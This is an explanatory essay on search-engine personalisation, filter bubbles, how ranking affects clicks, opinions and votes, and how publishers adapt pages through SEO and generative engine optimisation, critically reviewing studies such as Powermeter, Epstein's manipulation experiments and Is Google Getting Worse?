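Some newer evidence suggests that browsing history affects results. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) used bots with different browsing histories to send several search engines queries about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The bots weren't logged in to any account, but history still increased the variation in their results, though the difference was statistically significant only on Google. The bots' histories were short and crude, so real ones might have a larger effect. However, results also varied more on DuckDuckGo, which says it uses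 no personal data, so that increase looks like noise. The study is a good reason to repeat the 2013 tests, but it covered a single contentious topic, so it can't show how much history affects search in general.

### The filter-bubble claim

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that personalisation was giving each person "a unique universe of information" in which they would mostly meet views they already held. He illustrated this with screenshots from two friends who had searched Google for "Egypt" and received very different results. For an article in *Slate*, Jacob Weisberg had five people run searches, and their results were very similar. Both tests were too small to be conclusive.

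Krafft and colleagues break the filter bubble claim into four conditions: (1) the software tailors results to individuals, (2) the results overlap little, (3) they differ in political content, and (4) people rarely use other sources. In the German data, the first two conditions were only weakly met for ordinary political searches. The clearest bubble they found separated people Google classified as German speakers from those it classified as foreigners. They also cite German research showing that people get their news from various sources, which makes the fourth condition doubtful too.

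These audits used queries researchers had chosen. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (*Nature*, 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded what people saw when they searched for their own purposes. Around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, participants let software in their browsers log the Google results they saw, the results they clicked and the other sites they visited. The researchers compared the partisanship and reliability of the news sites across these three groups.

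In both years, the news that people clicked on or visited by other routes matched their party more closely than the news in their search results. It also included more unreliable sites. Party identity had only a small and inconsistent relationship with what Google showed people.

This is better evidence against a political filter bubble than any paired-account test, because the results people saw reflected both personalisation and their choice of query. Even together, these produced little partisan difference on average. However, the researchers scored whole sites, so they would have missed Democrats and Republicans seeing different articles from the same newspaper. The average could also hide a small group with very one-sided results.

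Ranking still matters despite this finding, because readers choose from the links it shows them. If one link in ten leads to a partisan site, a committed reader can click that link every time, so partisan sites make up 10% of the links they see and 100% of the links they click.

### Different questions, different results

People can also get different information because they search in different words. Someone worried about nuclear power might search for "nuclear power dangers", and a supporter for "nuclear power safety record". The software ranks pages higher when they match the words in the query, so the two get different lists. Each would get the other's list by typing the other's query, so a paired-account audit would correctly show no personalisation.

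Suppose that eight of the ten results for "dangers" are critical of nuclear power, compared with three of the ten for "safety record". If 80% of opponents use the first query and 20% the second, they see an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 critical links. If supporters do the reverse, they see an average of 4. In this invented example, wording alone produces a gap of three links in ten, which is larger than the difference between the results two German volunteers saw when searching for a politician.

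Robertson and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps are small across all searches, probably because most queries have no political slant. The gaps could still be large for the few questions on which someone is making up their mind. Switching off personalisation would not help, but showing some results for the opposite wording might.

### Answers that draw on other accounts

The audits above compared lists of links. In 2026, Google began personalising answers written by a language model, using information from outside its search engine. The feature, Personal Intelligence, works in AI Mode, a version of Google Search in which the model answers users' questions. It launched on 22 January for paying US subscribers who chose to connect their Gmail and Google Photos accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026).

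Google's launch post, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, describes someone planning a family trip. AI Mode can find the hotel booking in their email and suggest an old-fashioned ice cream parlour because their photos include many selfies with ice cream. If they ask for a coat, it can take account of their favourite brands and a flight to Chicago in March. Google warns that the software may connect unrelated things or misunderstand the context.

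In March, Google made the feature more widely available in the United States (Google, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). By November, it could also use Google Calendar. *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) then announced that people could also connect Google Wallet, and that they would be able to connect Google Drive and the Gemini chatbot app in the following weeks.

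In the November announcement, Google also said that AI Mode and AI Overviews, the generated answers on its ordinary results page, would start to reflect a person's recent searches, even if that person connects nothing new. Mynavi News' *Google検索が財布や文書、AIとの会話まで把握、個人情報を活用した検索機能を拡充* (2026) explains that someone planning a trip could begin a new thread and get answers that build on their earlier research. In 2012, one query stopped influencing the next after ten minutes. Google also plans an icon that shows people which personal information AI Mode used, and they can correct it by saying, for example, that they are no longer vegetarian.

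It is less clear whether any of this affects the ordinary links. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Expansion Of Personal Intelligence Will Change SEO* notes that Google's announcement uses "Search" loosely and that people in the industry disagree about what it covers. A Google help page says connecting an account gives all of Google's search services, including Maps, News and Shopping, access to it, but the personalisation the page describes is in AI Mode.

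Google says on the same page that it doesn't train its models directly on anyone's inbox, but it does train them on summaries and excerpts of emails that the software used to answer a question. When an email is short, the "summary" may be the whole email. Human reviewers also see some of this material, after Google has taken steps to remove personal information.

Auditing such answers will be harder than comparing links. A new account has no hotel bookings or receipts, so researchers would have to create a plausible history for each test account. A language model may also word its answer differently each time, so two matched accounts could get different text even without personalisation. Researchers would need to compare what the answers recommend or claim, because comparing their wording would make almost every answer look personalised.

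AI agents could do some of this work. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, with a fixed background and political outlook. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. The researchers could then estimate

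Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where E is an average over accounts, Y is an outcome such as the share of political posts, π is the persona's way of behaving, and s₀ and s₁ are two versions of the visible profile. This extends the paired-account method to accounts that react to what they see.

Changing the profile had almost no effect on average across all personas, but it had effects in both directions for individual personas. This result is about a social media feed and can't be carried over to search. However, it shows a weakness in the older search audits, which mostly reported averages. If an age setting moved a link up for some users and down for others, the effects could have cancelled out in the average.

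For ordinary links, the low estimates are still the best available, but the most careful ones date from 2012 and 2013, before Google used deep learning in its ranking. A reasonable guess is that location and language still explain most of the differences, and that history matters more than the early tests found. The estimates don't apply to generated answers that use a person's email, photos or recent searches, because Google designed those answers to differ between people. Google's announcements give no figures for how many people have connected their accounts, and there appears to be no outside audit of the feature.

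## How ranking affects clicks, opinions and votes

If most people who type the same query see nearly the same links, a change in the ranking reaches all of them at once. Researchers have measured well how such a change affects clicks. They know less about how it affects opinions, because nearly all the experiments used imitation search engines. Nobody has measured the effect on votes in a real election.

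### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the company switched to algorithm f, and dist is the distance between the two. In search, z might be whether the person clicks a particular link. Performative power is the average change in behaviour under whichever available algorithm would change it most.

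Outsiders can't test every algorithm Google could use, but they can find a lower bound on Google's performative power by measuring the causal effect of position (how many clicks a page loses purely by moving from first place to second). Swapping the top two results is one change Google could make, so the largest effect of any change must be at least as large as the effect of this swap. The argument assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person clicks. That is reasonable over a few days, but less so over months if engineers train the ranking on those clicks.

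Hardt and colleagues apply this to an earlier study of search advertising, in which Narayanan and Kalyanam compared ads in neighbouring slots. They found that the top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second. The second slot averaged about 0.0233 clicks per showing, so 10,000 showings would bring about 233 clicks there and 281 in the top slot, 21% more.

A company can have performative power without using it, and Hardt and colleagues say that showing that this power causes harm takes further argument. In their theoretical model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, while two firms offering identical services have none, because people go to whichever treats them better. The model probably overstates how much competition would restrain a search engine, because people can only leave over a bad ranking if they notice it, which is hard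 if they never see the better page.

### Rearranging real results pages

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google demoted rival price-comparison sites in its search results while showing its own shopping service in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. One issue in the case was how many clicks a site loses when it is demoted in this way. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without Google's help.

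They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 people installed. Whenever one of them searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random, and moved or hid items before the page appeared. It never added anything. Besides the unaltered page, there were six arrangements on Google:

- the first and second links swapped
- the first and third links swapped
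- the second and third links swapped
- top ads and shopping boxes hidden
- top ads and shopping boxes hidden, and the first two links swapped
- only shopping boxes hidden

If someone repeated a query or reloaded the page, they saw the links in the same arrangement. From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable, almost 99% of them on Google. The researchers excluded each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they had just joined a study.

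| Change | Link that loses clicks | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| First and second links swapped | Google's first choice | 44% |
| First and third links swapped | Google's first choice | about 63% |
| Second and third links swapped | Google's second choice | 39% |
| Shopping box added | Google's first choice | 23% |
| Shopping box added, first and second links swapped | Google's first choice | 53% |
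| Ads and box added, first and second links swapped | Google's first choice | 66% |

The last three rows cover only searches where Google showed a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The researchers estimated the box's effect by comparing ordinary pages with pages where the extension had hidden it.

In the first row, the link's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The standard correction for position bias assumes that position affects only whether people look at a link. If so, about 56% as many people look at the link in second position as at the link in first. The loss of 19 percentage points is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks on its top result. The swap with the third link raises that bound to 27 points.

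Whichever link stood first got the most clicks on average, even when it was Google's second or third choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it looks like the best choice on the data its own use produces. All the swapped rankings came close to being performatively stable, as in the example of the currency converters. Google's first choice still attracted more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice did there, so Google's order wasn't arbitrary.

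This is strong evidence, because the experiment was randomised and people were searching for their own purposes. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample doesn't represent searchers in general. But the Commission had reported a loss of similar size in the UK when a link dropped two places, which suggests that the result isn't limited to this group.

The true bound is probably much higher, since Google can move a page to the bottom of the list or leave it out. But users will tolerate only so much. An experiment on Bing for the Commission's case had to stop after a week because the rearranged results were noticeably worse.

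Powermeter didn't store queries, to protect privacy, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues couldn't tell whether people follow the ranking as closely when they search for a politician as when they search for shoes. They did find that position mattered more for queries with many matching pages.

### From clicks to opinions

A change in clicks affects opinions only if the pages disagree and people read them. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. It concluded that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and much further in some demographic groups.

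The first experiments used the same Australian election as Epstein's later test of search suggestions, according to a *Wired* article excerpted in The Stream's *Could Google Sway an Election?* One group saw real articles favourable to one candidate at the top of a mock results page, another saw articles favourable to the opponent, and a control group saw a mixture. In one version, the researchers disguised the bias by moving a single unfavourable article up to third or fourth place, and the effect was at least as large.

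Later papers from Epstein's group describe the procedure in more detail. As in the search-suggestion experiment, participants state a preference before and after searching. The mock search engine, Kadoodle, offers 30 results on five pages, and independent raters have scored each linked web page for how strongly it favours either candidate. One group sees the results ordered from most to least favourable to one candidate, another sees the reverse order, and the control group sees results that alternate between the candidates.

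Every group can therefore open the same 30 pages, but the order matters because people mostly open links near the top. Someone who opens five links from a list sorted in one candidate's favour may read only favourable articles, while someone who opens five from the alternating list gets two or three of each kind. The first person could have found the critical articles on the fifth page of results, but few people go that far.

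As with the search-suggestion experiment, the effect would probably be smaller on a real search engine. A results page about a candidate usually includes the candidate's own site, an encyclopedia article and news from several outlets, so biased ordering would have much less effect on what people read.

### What "20% or more" means

Like the search-suggestion experiment, these studies report the relative change in a candidate's supporters, which Epstein calls "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

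VMP = 100 × (p′ − p) / p

Here p is the number of people who supported the favoured candidate before the search, and p′ is the number afterwards. If support rises from 40 people in 100 to 55, VMP is 15/40, or 37.5%, but the rise is only 15 percentage points. The same 15 people would give a VMP of 150% if the candidate had started with 10 supporters, or 25% with 60. When a group starts out evenly split, the change in percentage points is half the VMP, so a VMP of 20% means a shift of about ten undecided voters in a hundred.

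Even researchers on the project have described the measure wrongly. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, says the 2015 study showed that biased results can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". In an evenly split group of 100 voters, a VMP of 80% would mean that the number of supporters rose from 50 to 90, a shift of 40 voters. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, examined the same claim in Epstein's articles and interviews, where he said that as many as 80% of voters in some groups could be shifted. Many established newspapers and magazines had reported the study's results.

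### When voters know the candidates

The early experiments, in which Americans read about an Australian election, produced a VMP of about 48%. Those participants knew little about the candidates beyond a short biography, so a few articles could easily decide their view. For the last experiment in the 2015 study, Epstein and Robertson recruited voters in India during the 2014 general election. These voters knew the candidates much better, and the effect was smaller.

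*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) provides a more informative test. It reports three experiments with 1,488 people in total, but only one, with 528 people, involved search. The other two used imitations of X and of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The search experiment took place in May 2016 with US voters who hadn't decided between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. On average, participants rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10.

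Of these, 176 people saw biased results in one search and another 176 saw them in three searches in a row. The rest were controls. The head counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and test statistics.

| Group | VMP | Supporters of the favoured candidate, out of 176 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 11.5% | 96 → 107 | 6 |
| Three searches, after the first | 14.3% | 84 → 96 | 7 |
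| Three searches, after the second | 20.2% | 84 → 101 | 10 |
| Three searches, after the third | 22.6% | 84 → 103 | 11 |

When the candidates were well known, a single search with heavily biased results moved six or seven in every hundred undecided voters. This is probably the best available estimate for a presidential election. It is well below the headline figures, but still a large effect for a few minutes of reading.

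The forced choice may make the effect look larger than it is. On an 11-point preference scale, participants' average moved by only 0.4 to 0.6 of a point, but a change that small can flip the answer of someone near the middle who has to name a candidate. Most of the movement came from lower opinions of the opponent. After the first of three searches, the average impression of the favoured candidate rose by 0.24 on a 10-point scale, while that of the opponent fell by 0.67.

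Epstein and colleagues conclude that the effect accumulates with repetition, and that earlier experiments with one search may have underestimated it. The second search did add to the effect, but the third added only about two people. The two groups had identical first searches and still differed by 2.8 percentage points of VMP, more than the 2.4 the third search added. All three searches took place in one sitting, with some of the same pages, and participants answered the same questions four times, so some may have guessed what the study was about.

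The experiments don't show how long any of the changes lasted, a limitation noted in the paper. Duration matters more than the number of searches. If the effect lasts for weeks, a moderate bias could build up over a campaign, as Epstein and colleagues fear. An effect that fades within a day would change a vote only if the voter saw biased results just before voting.

### Subjects other than elections

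Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the procedure on three other topics with 1,137 US residents in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* Only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic could take part. Supporters in the table are people in the two biased groups who chose the side their search results favoured.

| Subject | Supporters before | Supporters after | Relative gain | Change in percentage points |
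|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is artificial intelligence useful or dangerous? | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 13 |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 15 |
| Are people born gay, or do they choose to be? | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 10 |

The gain was smallest for sexual orientation, where participants were much more familiar with the arguments than for the other two subjects. This fits the pattern in the election experiments.

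Reading the pages changed opinions even when the order was balanced. In the fracking experiment, the control group moved 0.73 points against fracking on an 11-point scale. People whose results favoured fracking moved 0.70 points towards it, and people whose results opposed it moved 1.76 points away. Measured against the control group, the favourable order shifted opinions by 1.43 points and the opposing order by 1.03, so if anything the favourable order had the larger effect, despite the smaller raw change. The general drift against fracking has little effect on the combined figures in the table, because it increases one group's shift and reduces the other's.

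Between 29% and 50% of the people in the biased groups seem to have noticed the bias, judging by what they wrote when asked if anything had bothered them. Noticing the bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In a large US experiment in the 2015 study, the 8.6% who noticed it shifted further than the others. Epstein and Li suggest that people may put too much faith in computer output. Alternatively, people who read more pages may have been both more likely to notice the bias and more exposed to it.

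The data came from March 2016. Epstein and Li argued in 2024 that the results should still hold because search engines had changed little since then. Their argument is weaker now that Google often puts a generated answer above the links, because the order of the links doesn't influence someone who reads only the answer. Whether the answer itself persuades people is a separate question.

### Warnings and alternating results

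In 2017, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the election experiment with 3,600 people in 39 countries and got a VMP of 39.0%. An alert that the ranking was biased reduced VMP to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. If the groups started out about evenly split, the three VMPs correspond to roughly 20, 11 and 7 voters in a hundred. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect.

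The detailed alert was short but removed nearly two-thirds of the effect. However, the researchers knew which results were biased because they had arranged them. A real search engine, or a browser extension that checks its results, would have to determine whom each page favours, and people who keep seeing mistaken warnings soon start to ignore them.

A more basic problem is that alternation doesn't suit every search. It works for two candidates because a fair list should arguably treat them equally, but in a search on whether vaccines cause autism, it would give false pages half the places on the list. Epstein and Li accept that a general equal-time rule would make search results worthless, and suggest that the rule might be reserved for election candidates.

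### Evidence from other researchers

Most studies of the search engine manipulation effect come from Epstein and his co-authors. Epstein and Li write that other studies have partly or fully replicated the effect many times, and cite fifteen works. Epstein co-wrote at least eight of these. Several don't concern the ranking of search results, including one on whether people will disclose personal information and another on messages sent through Twitter.

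In an independent study, *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge whether medical treatments worked. People made more wrong decisions when shown results that leaned towards incorrect information than when shown no results. This supports the idea that search results can change minds, including on questions with right answers. But the experiment also varied how much of the information was correct, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

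*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) introduced an automatic score for how biased a list of results is, and tested whether the score predicted changes in opinion. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as one defending anarchism, then used a search engine that returned a manipulated list of up to ten results, and rated their agreement again. The study ran 200 trials with real articles and 200 with synthetic ones.

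The score helped to predict the change in opinion only when people had clicked on an article. Among those who clicked, its predictive value was clear for the real articles and for both sets combined. People clicked less often when the articles were synthetic. The effect therefore seems to depend on reading, and a biased list may have little effect on people who only glance at it. This matters because many real searches end without a click.

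No outside group appears to have repeated the original election experiment in full with a preregistered plan, which commits researchers to their methods and analysis before they see the data. The 2025 study wasn't preregistered either. The general finding is still plausible, though the size of the effect is much less certain. The finding requires only that people mostly read what is near the top, which Powermeter confirmed on real results pages, and that people with weak opinions are influenced by what they read.

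Research still lacks a field experiment that measures people's opinions over several weeks while they search for their own purposes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a similar experiment on social media. A browser extension intercepted posts on participants' real X feeds, sent them to a server for scoring and reordered them before they appeared. This changed affective polarisation, which is how people feel about supporters of the other party. The finding doesn't carry over to search, where people ask for something specific and do so less often, but researchers could use the same method there. Powermeter already reorders real search results, so they would mainly need to add opinion surveys and recruit far more people.

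### Has a search engine changed an election?

Epstein has gone much further than claiming that ranking can influence opinions. In *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (2016), he wrote that Google had probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections for several years. He supported this with experiments on more than 10,000 people from 39 countries.

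Experiments of this kind can't establish that claim. They estimate what would happen if results were heavily biased, and say nothing about whether real results are. Suppose a share u of voters are undecided, a share s of those use search to read about the candidates, and biased results move a net share d of these people from one candidate to the other. Each of them takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by

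2 × u × s × d

If 10% of voters are undecided, half of them search, and results as biased as those in the Clinton–Trump experiment move 7% of those searchers, the margin changes by 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.07, or 0.7 percentage points. That could decide a very close election. This estimate assumes that all those searchers see results as one-sided as Kadoodle's, and that the effect lasts until they vote, despite what they hear from television, friends and the campaigns. If real results had a tenth of the effect, the margin would change by 0.07 points, and very few national elections are that close.

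Epstein and Li answer that search differs from other influences because opponents can't counter it. A campaign can respond to a television advertisement with one of its own, but it can't buy a rival ranking, and in most countries nearly everyone uses the same search engine. This is a good reason to worry about what a biased ranking could do, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is biased.

Audits of real results have mostly found little sign of a consistent political tilt. Robertson, Epstein's co-author on the 2015 study, later led some of the most careful audits. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) collected results from the browsers of 187 people after Trump's inauguration. They scored each website by whether registered Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share it on Twitter. Results near the bottom of the page leaned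 further left than those near the top, so Google's ordering moved the average lean to the right. The lean also varied considerably between queries. Robertson's 2023 study of people's own searches, noted earlier, found little link between their party and their results.

Even if Google's results leaned towards one party, that wouldn't by itself show that Google favours it. If seven of the ten most reliable articles on a subject come from newspapers with mostly left-leaning readers, a ranking by reliability will lean left. *The Economist* (2019), in *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics*, tried to allow for this by using each news site's audience and record for accuracy to predict how often it should appear. Left-wing sites didn't appear more often than predicted. This finding depends on how one measures accuracy, and people who think the fact-checkers are biased won't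 accept it.

Epstein reads the evidence differently. His group has recorded what voters see online since 2016, and by March 2025 it had a politically balanced panel of more than 16,000 registered voters in all 50 US states. Epstein and colleagues say they have sometimes found political content that was biased in one direction every day for months before an election, but that they can't yet measure exactly how often voters see it. One can't put a figure into the calculation above without that measure and a baseline for what unbiased results would look like.

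Epstein is right that search results leave little trace. Google assembles each page on request, and outsiders cannot later look up what undecided voters saw in the last week of a campaign. Recording a sample of real results pages before an election is therefore useful even to people who expect it to find nothing.

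## How publishers adapt to ranking, and what searchers then find

Publishers can move a page up the search results by changing it. This practice, search engine optimisation (SEO), is often harmless and sometimes useful, as when a publisher replaces a vague title with a clear one. But it means that the signals a search engine relies on come partly from people who want to influence them.

### Links made for the ranking

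Links were the first important case. PageRank, the method on which Google's founders built their search engine, treated a link as a sign that one publisher thought another's page was worth visiting. A link from a highly rated page counted for more:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page q that links to page p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. With d at 0.85, a page with a score of 0.04 and four links adds 0.0085 to the score of each page it links to.

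At first, people made links for their readers and didn't know that a search engine would count them. Good pages attracted links, so Google could reason backwards from links to quality. That inference works only while few poor pages have many links. An invented example shows how it can fail:

| Situation | Share of pages that are good | Good pages with many links | Poor pages with many links | Chance that a page with many links is good |
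|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes links for the ranking | 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Poor pages acquire links | 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| Poor pages also multiply | 5% | 80% | 30% | 12% |

No good page gets worse in this example, but a link count that used to be fairly reliable becomes nearly useless.

The last row shows a more serious worry than cheating, which is that ranking changes what people publish on the web. By 2010, some companies were paying writers a few dollars an article to cover whatever people searched for and advertisers would pay to appear beside. Such a page needs enough of the right words to rank well, but it shouldn't be too informative, because a satisfied reader has no reason to click on an advertisement. The money it earns could have gone to a more careful publisher. Search engines struggle to stop this because a publisher can spend an hour on one page, while the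 software has to assess billions of pages using little computation on each. A formula meant to find good pages can therefore direct advertising money to bad ones, though neither Google nor its users want that.

Google keeps revising its signals and penalises sites that it catches manipulating links. It also logs what searchers do after clicking, which publishers don't control directly, although they can fake clicks as well as links. Combining many signals makes manipulation harder, but more profitable for the few who succeed.

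Search engines have to rank pages by proxies for quality, because neither software nor human raters can observe quality directly. The question is therefore whether engineers can improve these proxies faster than publishers can corrupt them. It seems they sometimes can, since Kim still listed links among Google's basic signals in 2025.

A page made for the ranking may do harm even if readers can't tell it from a good one. For example, a review of ten vacuum cleaners by someone who has tested none of them can look good and still be worthless. A recipe made for the ranking may do no such harm, because readers can try it for themselves.

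### Why ranking by relevance can narrow the web

Honest publishers also respond to ranking, and Kurland and Tennenholtz argue in *Competitive Search* (2022) that the consequences go well beyond spam. They model search as a game in which publishers choose what to write and the ranking determines who gets the readers.

Most ranking methods rest on the probability ranking principle, which puts the page most likely to be relevant first. This is the best policy for a single query if the pages never change. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proved that it can stop being the best when publishers rewrite their pages in response to the ranking.

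Suppose 100 people search for help with their bicycles, and each reads only the top result. Ninety have a puncture and ten have a broken hub gear. One publisher has a page that covers both problems and would satisfy 80% of each group. No other page covers hub gears. A rival's page covers only punctures and would satisfy 85% of the people with punctures. If the first publisher cut the section on hub gears, its page would be more focused and would satisfy 90% of them.

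| Ranking | Section on hub gears | Visits to the first publisher | People satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Kept | 10 | 84.5 |
| Most relevant first | Cut | 90 | 81 |
| Near-ties in random order | Kept | 55 | 82.25 |
| Near-ties in random order | Cut | 45 | 78.75 |

If the most relevant page always comes first, the publisher gains 80 visits by cutting the section on hub gears, and the ten people with broken hub gears find nothing. Fewer people are then satisfied overall, even though each ranking was correct for its query. If the software puts pages with nearly equal scores in random order, the publisher does better by keeping the section. Some people with punctures then get a slightly worse page, but more people are satisfied overall than under strict relevance ranking with the section gone.

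Ben Basat and colleagues found that relevance ranking is optimal when every page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well. It can be suboptimal when pages cover several topics or when some publishers write better than others, and adding randomness to the ranking sometimes helps. The randomness here is meant to change what people publish, whereas in the earlier work on click data it can help a search engine discover good new pages.

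Competition can also make pages more alike. Publishers don't know the ranking formula, but they can see which pages have done well. *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* describes a contest in which students wrote texts for given queries and earned bonus marks for ranking high. After each round, they saw the rankings and one another's texts. They tended to make their texts more like the earlier winners, as the theory had predicted.

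*The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) found that under relevance ranking, publishers who keep rewriting their pages often fail to reach a stable state, in which none of them would gain by changing their page again. A search engine could counter the copying by rewarding pages that differ from those ranked above them, but *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that more varied results can make the web less stable. The paper also describes a way to design rankings that reward variety and are guaranteed to allow a stable state.

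These models show what publishers have an incentive to do, but not how much useful material they have removed. They usually assume that publishers care only about their rank, and some assume that publishers know the ranking formula. A hub-gear enthusiast might keep the section even if the page lost a lot of traffic as a result. The theory probably applies best to commercial subjects, where a higher position is worth money.

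### Has Google become worse?

Product reviews are one such subject. Many review sites contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked the results for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024). They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which passes on Google's results) in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

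For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by their words. It searched a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Pages identified as reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| Whole collection | 2.35% | 7% |

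Much of the gap between the search engines and the whole collection reflects the queries. Someone who types "best headphones" wants reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links. ChatNoir also found fewer reviews than Google did. If its share of reviews had matched Google's, and its share of affiliate pages had risen in proportion, about 25% of its results would have been affiliate pages, leaving only about 4 of the 11 percentage points between them. Bing's excess is harder to explain this way.

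The paper's abstract says that a majority of all search results use affiliate marketing. The counts above don't support this, though it may be true of the results that were reviews.

Pages in higher positions had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of −0.99 between position number and number of links. This correlation compares the averages for 20 positions, so it doesn't show that affiliate links almost determine a page's rank. Bevendorff and colleagues say their measurements can't predict where any individual page will rank.

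Two annotators also sorted the most common sites by hand. Spam made up 4 of the 45 sites for Startpage, 14 of 62 for Bing and 19 of 62 for DuckDuckGo. Only one of the Startpage sites was dedicated to publishing genuine product tests. The annotators often disagreed about whether a site was a magazine, a low-effort review farm or spam, which suggests that these categories have blurred.

Over the year, many spam sites disappeared from Google's results after ranking updates, and affiliate pages then slowly returned until the next update. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing's results started out worse but improved more. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages in Bing's results (the 95th percentile) fell by almost 70%. Search Engine Roundtable was therefore right to question the claim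 in a headline that the study had found Google getting worse.

Bevendorff and colleagues found a decline in one measure of text quality, the number of different words on a page divided by the total number of words. But this ratio normally falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. The highest-ranked pages were also longer, so the decline is weak evidence of worse writing.

The study can't show whether Google was better in 2015, because it has no data from before August 2022. It also covers only one kind of query, and the researchers didn't ask searchers whether the results helped them. It does provide good evidence of a continuing contest, in which each ranking update works for a while.

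Publishers also use the reputation of established sites to promote weaker pages. Google's quality score depends mostly on the site, so a mediocre page can rank well if it appears on a respected one. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common kind of site to enter the top 30 for the first time, and took this to mean that adding a low-quality review section pays. Google prohibits one version of this practice, in which third parties place pages on an established site to exploit its standing. When the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's enforcement, the company replied in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* that the policy protects people from deceptive, low-quality content. A respected newspaper may see the policy as a threat to legitimate income, and outsiders can't easily tell which pages deserve to be demoted.

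### Writing for language models

Language models make it easy to rewrite a page many times. Search engines also use them to write answers from several web pages, and publishers want those answers to cite or recommend their own pages. Marketers call trying to achieve this generative engine optimisation.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when many publishers do this at once. It used 20 queries from each of six areas, such as books, news and shopping, with five to ten documents per query. In each of 20 rounds, one language model ranked the documents, and a statistical program identified five features that distinguished the top 10% from the rest. A second model then rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to resemble the top 10%, with instructions to preserve the facts. On average, a lower-ranked document had about a 29% chance of being rewritten in each round.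 A third model, from a different company, graded quality.

At first, documents that resembled the winners tended to be better. After 20 rounds, the correlation between resemblance and quality, on a scale from −1 to 1, had fallen in all six areas. It fell by an average of 0.068, ranging from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for general web queries. When Gao and colleagues aimed the rewriting at random features instead, the correlation hardly changed for shopping and rose slightly for debates. For news, it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 in the main simulation, so rewriting alone may have caused about a third of that fall.

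These changes are small, and the documents generally didn't get worse. Their average quality stayed about the same in several areas and rose in shopping. Unlike the students' texts, they became only slightly more alike, if at all. The winning features became weaker evidence of quality, as links did. The simulation kept the ranking model fixed for all 20 rounds. A real search company would have changed it, but real publishers may be much less careful about preserving facts.

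The results probably also apply to generated answers. Gao and colleagues had the ranking model write an answer from the documents, and in about 85% of comparisons between a cited and an uncited document, the cited one had ranked higher.

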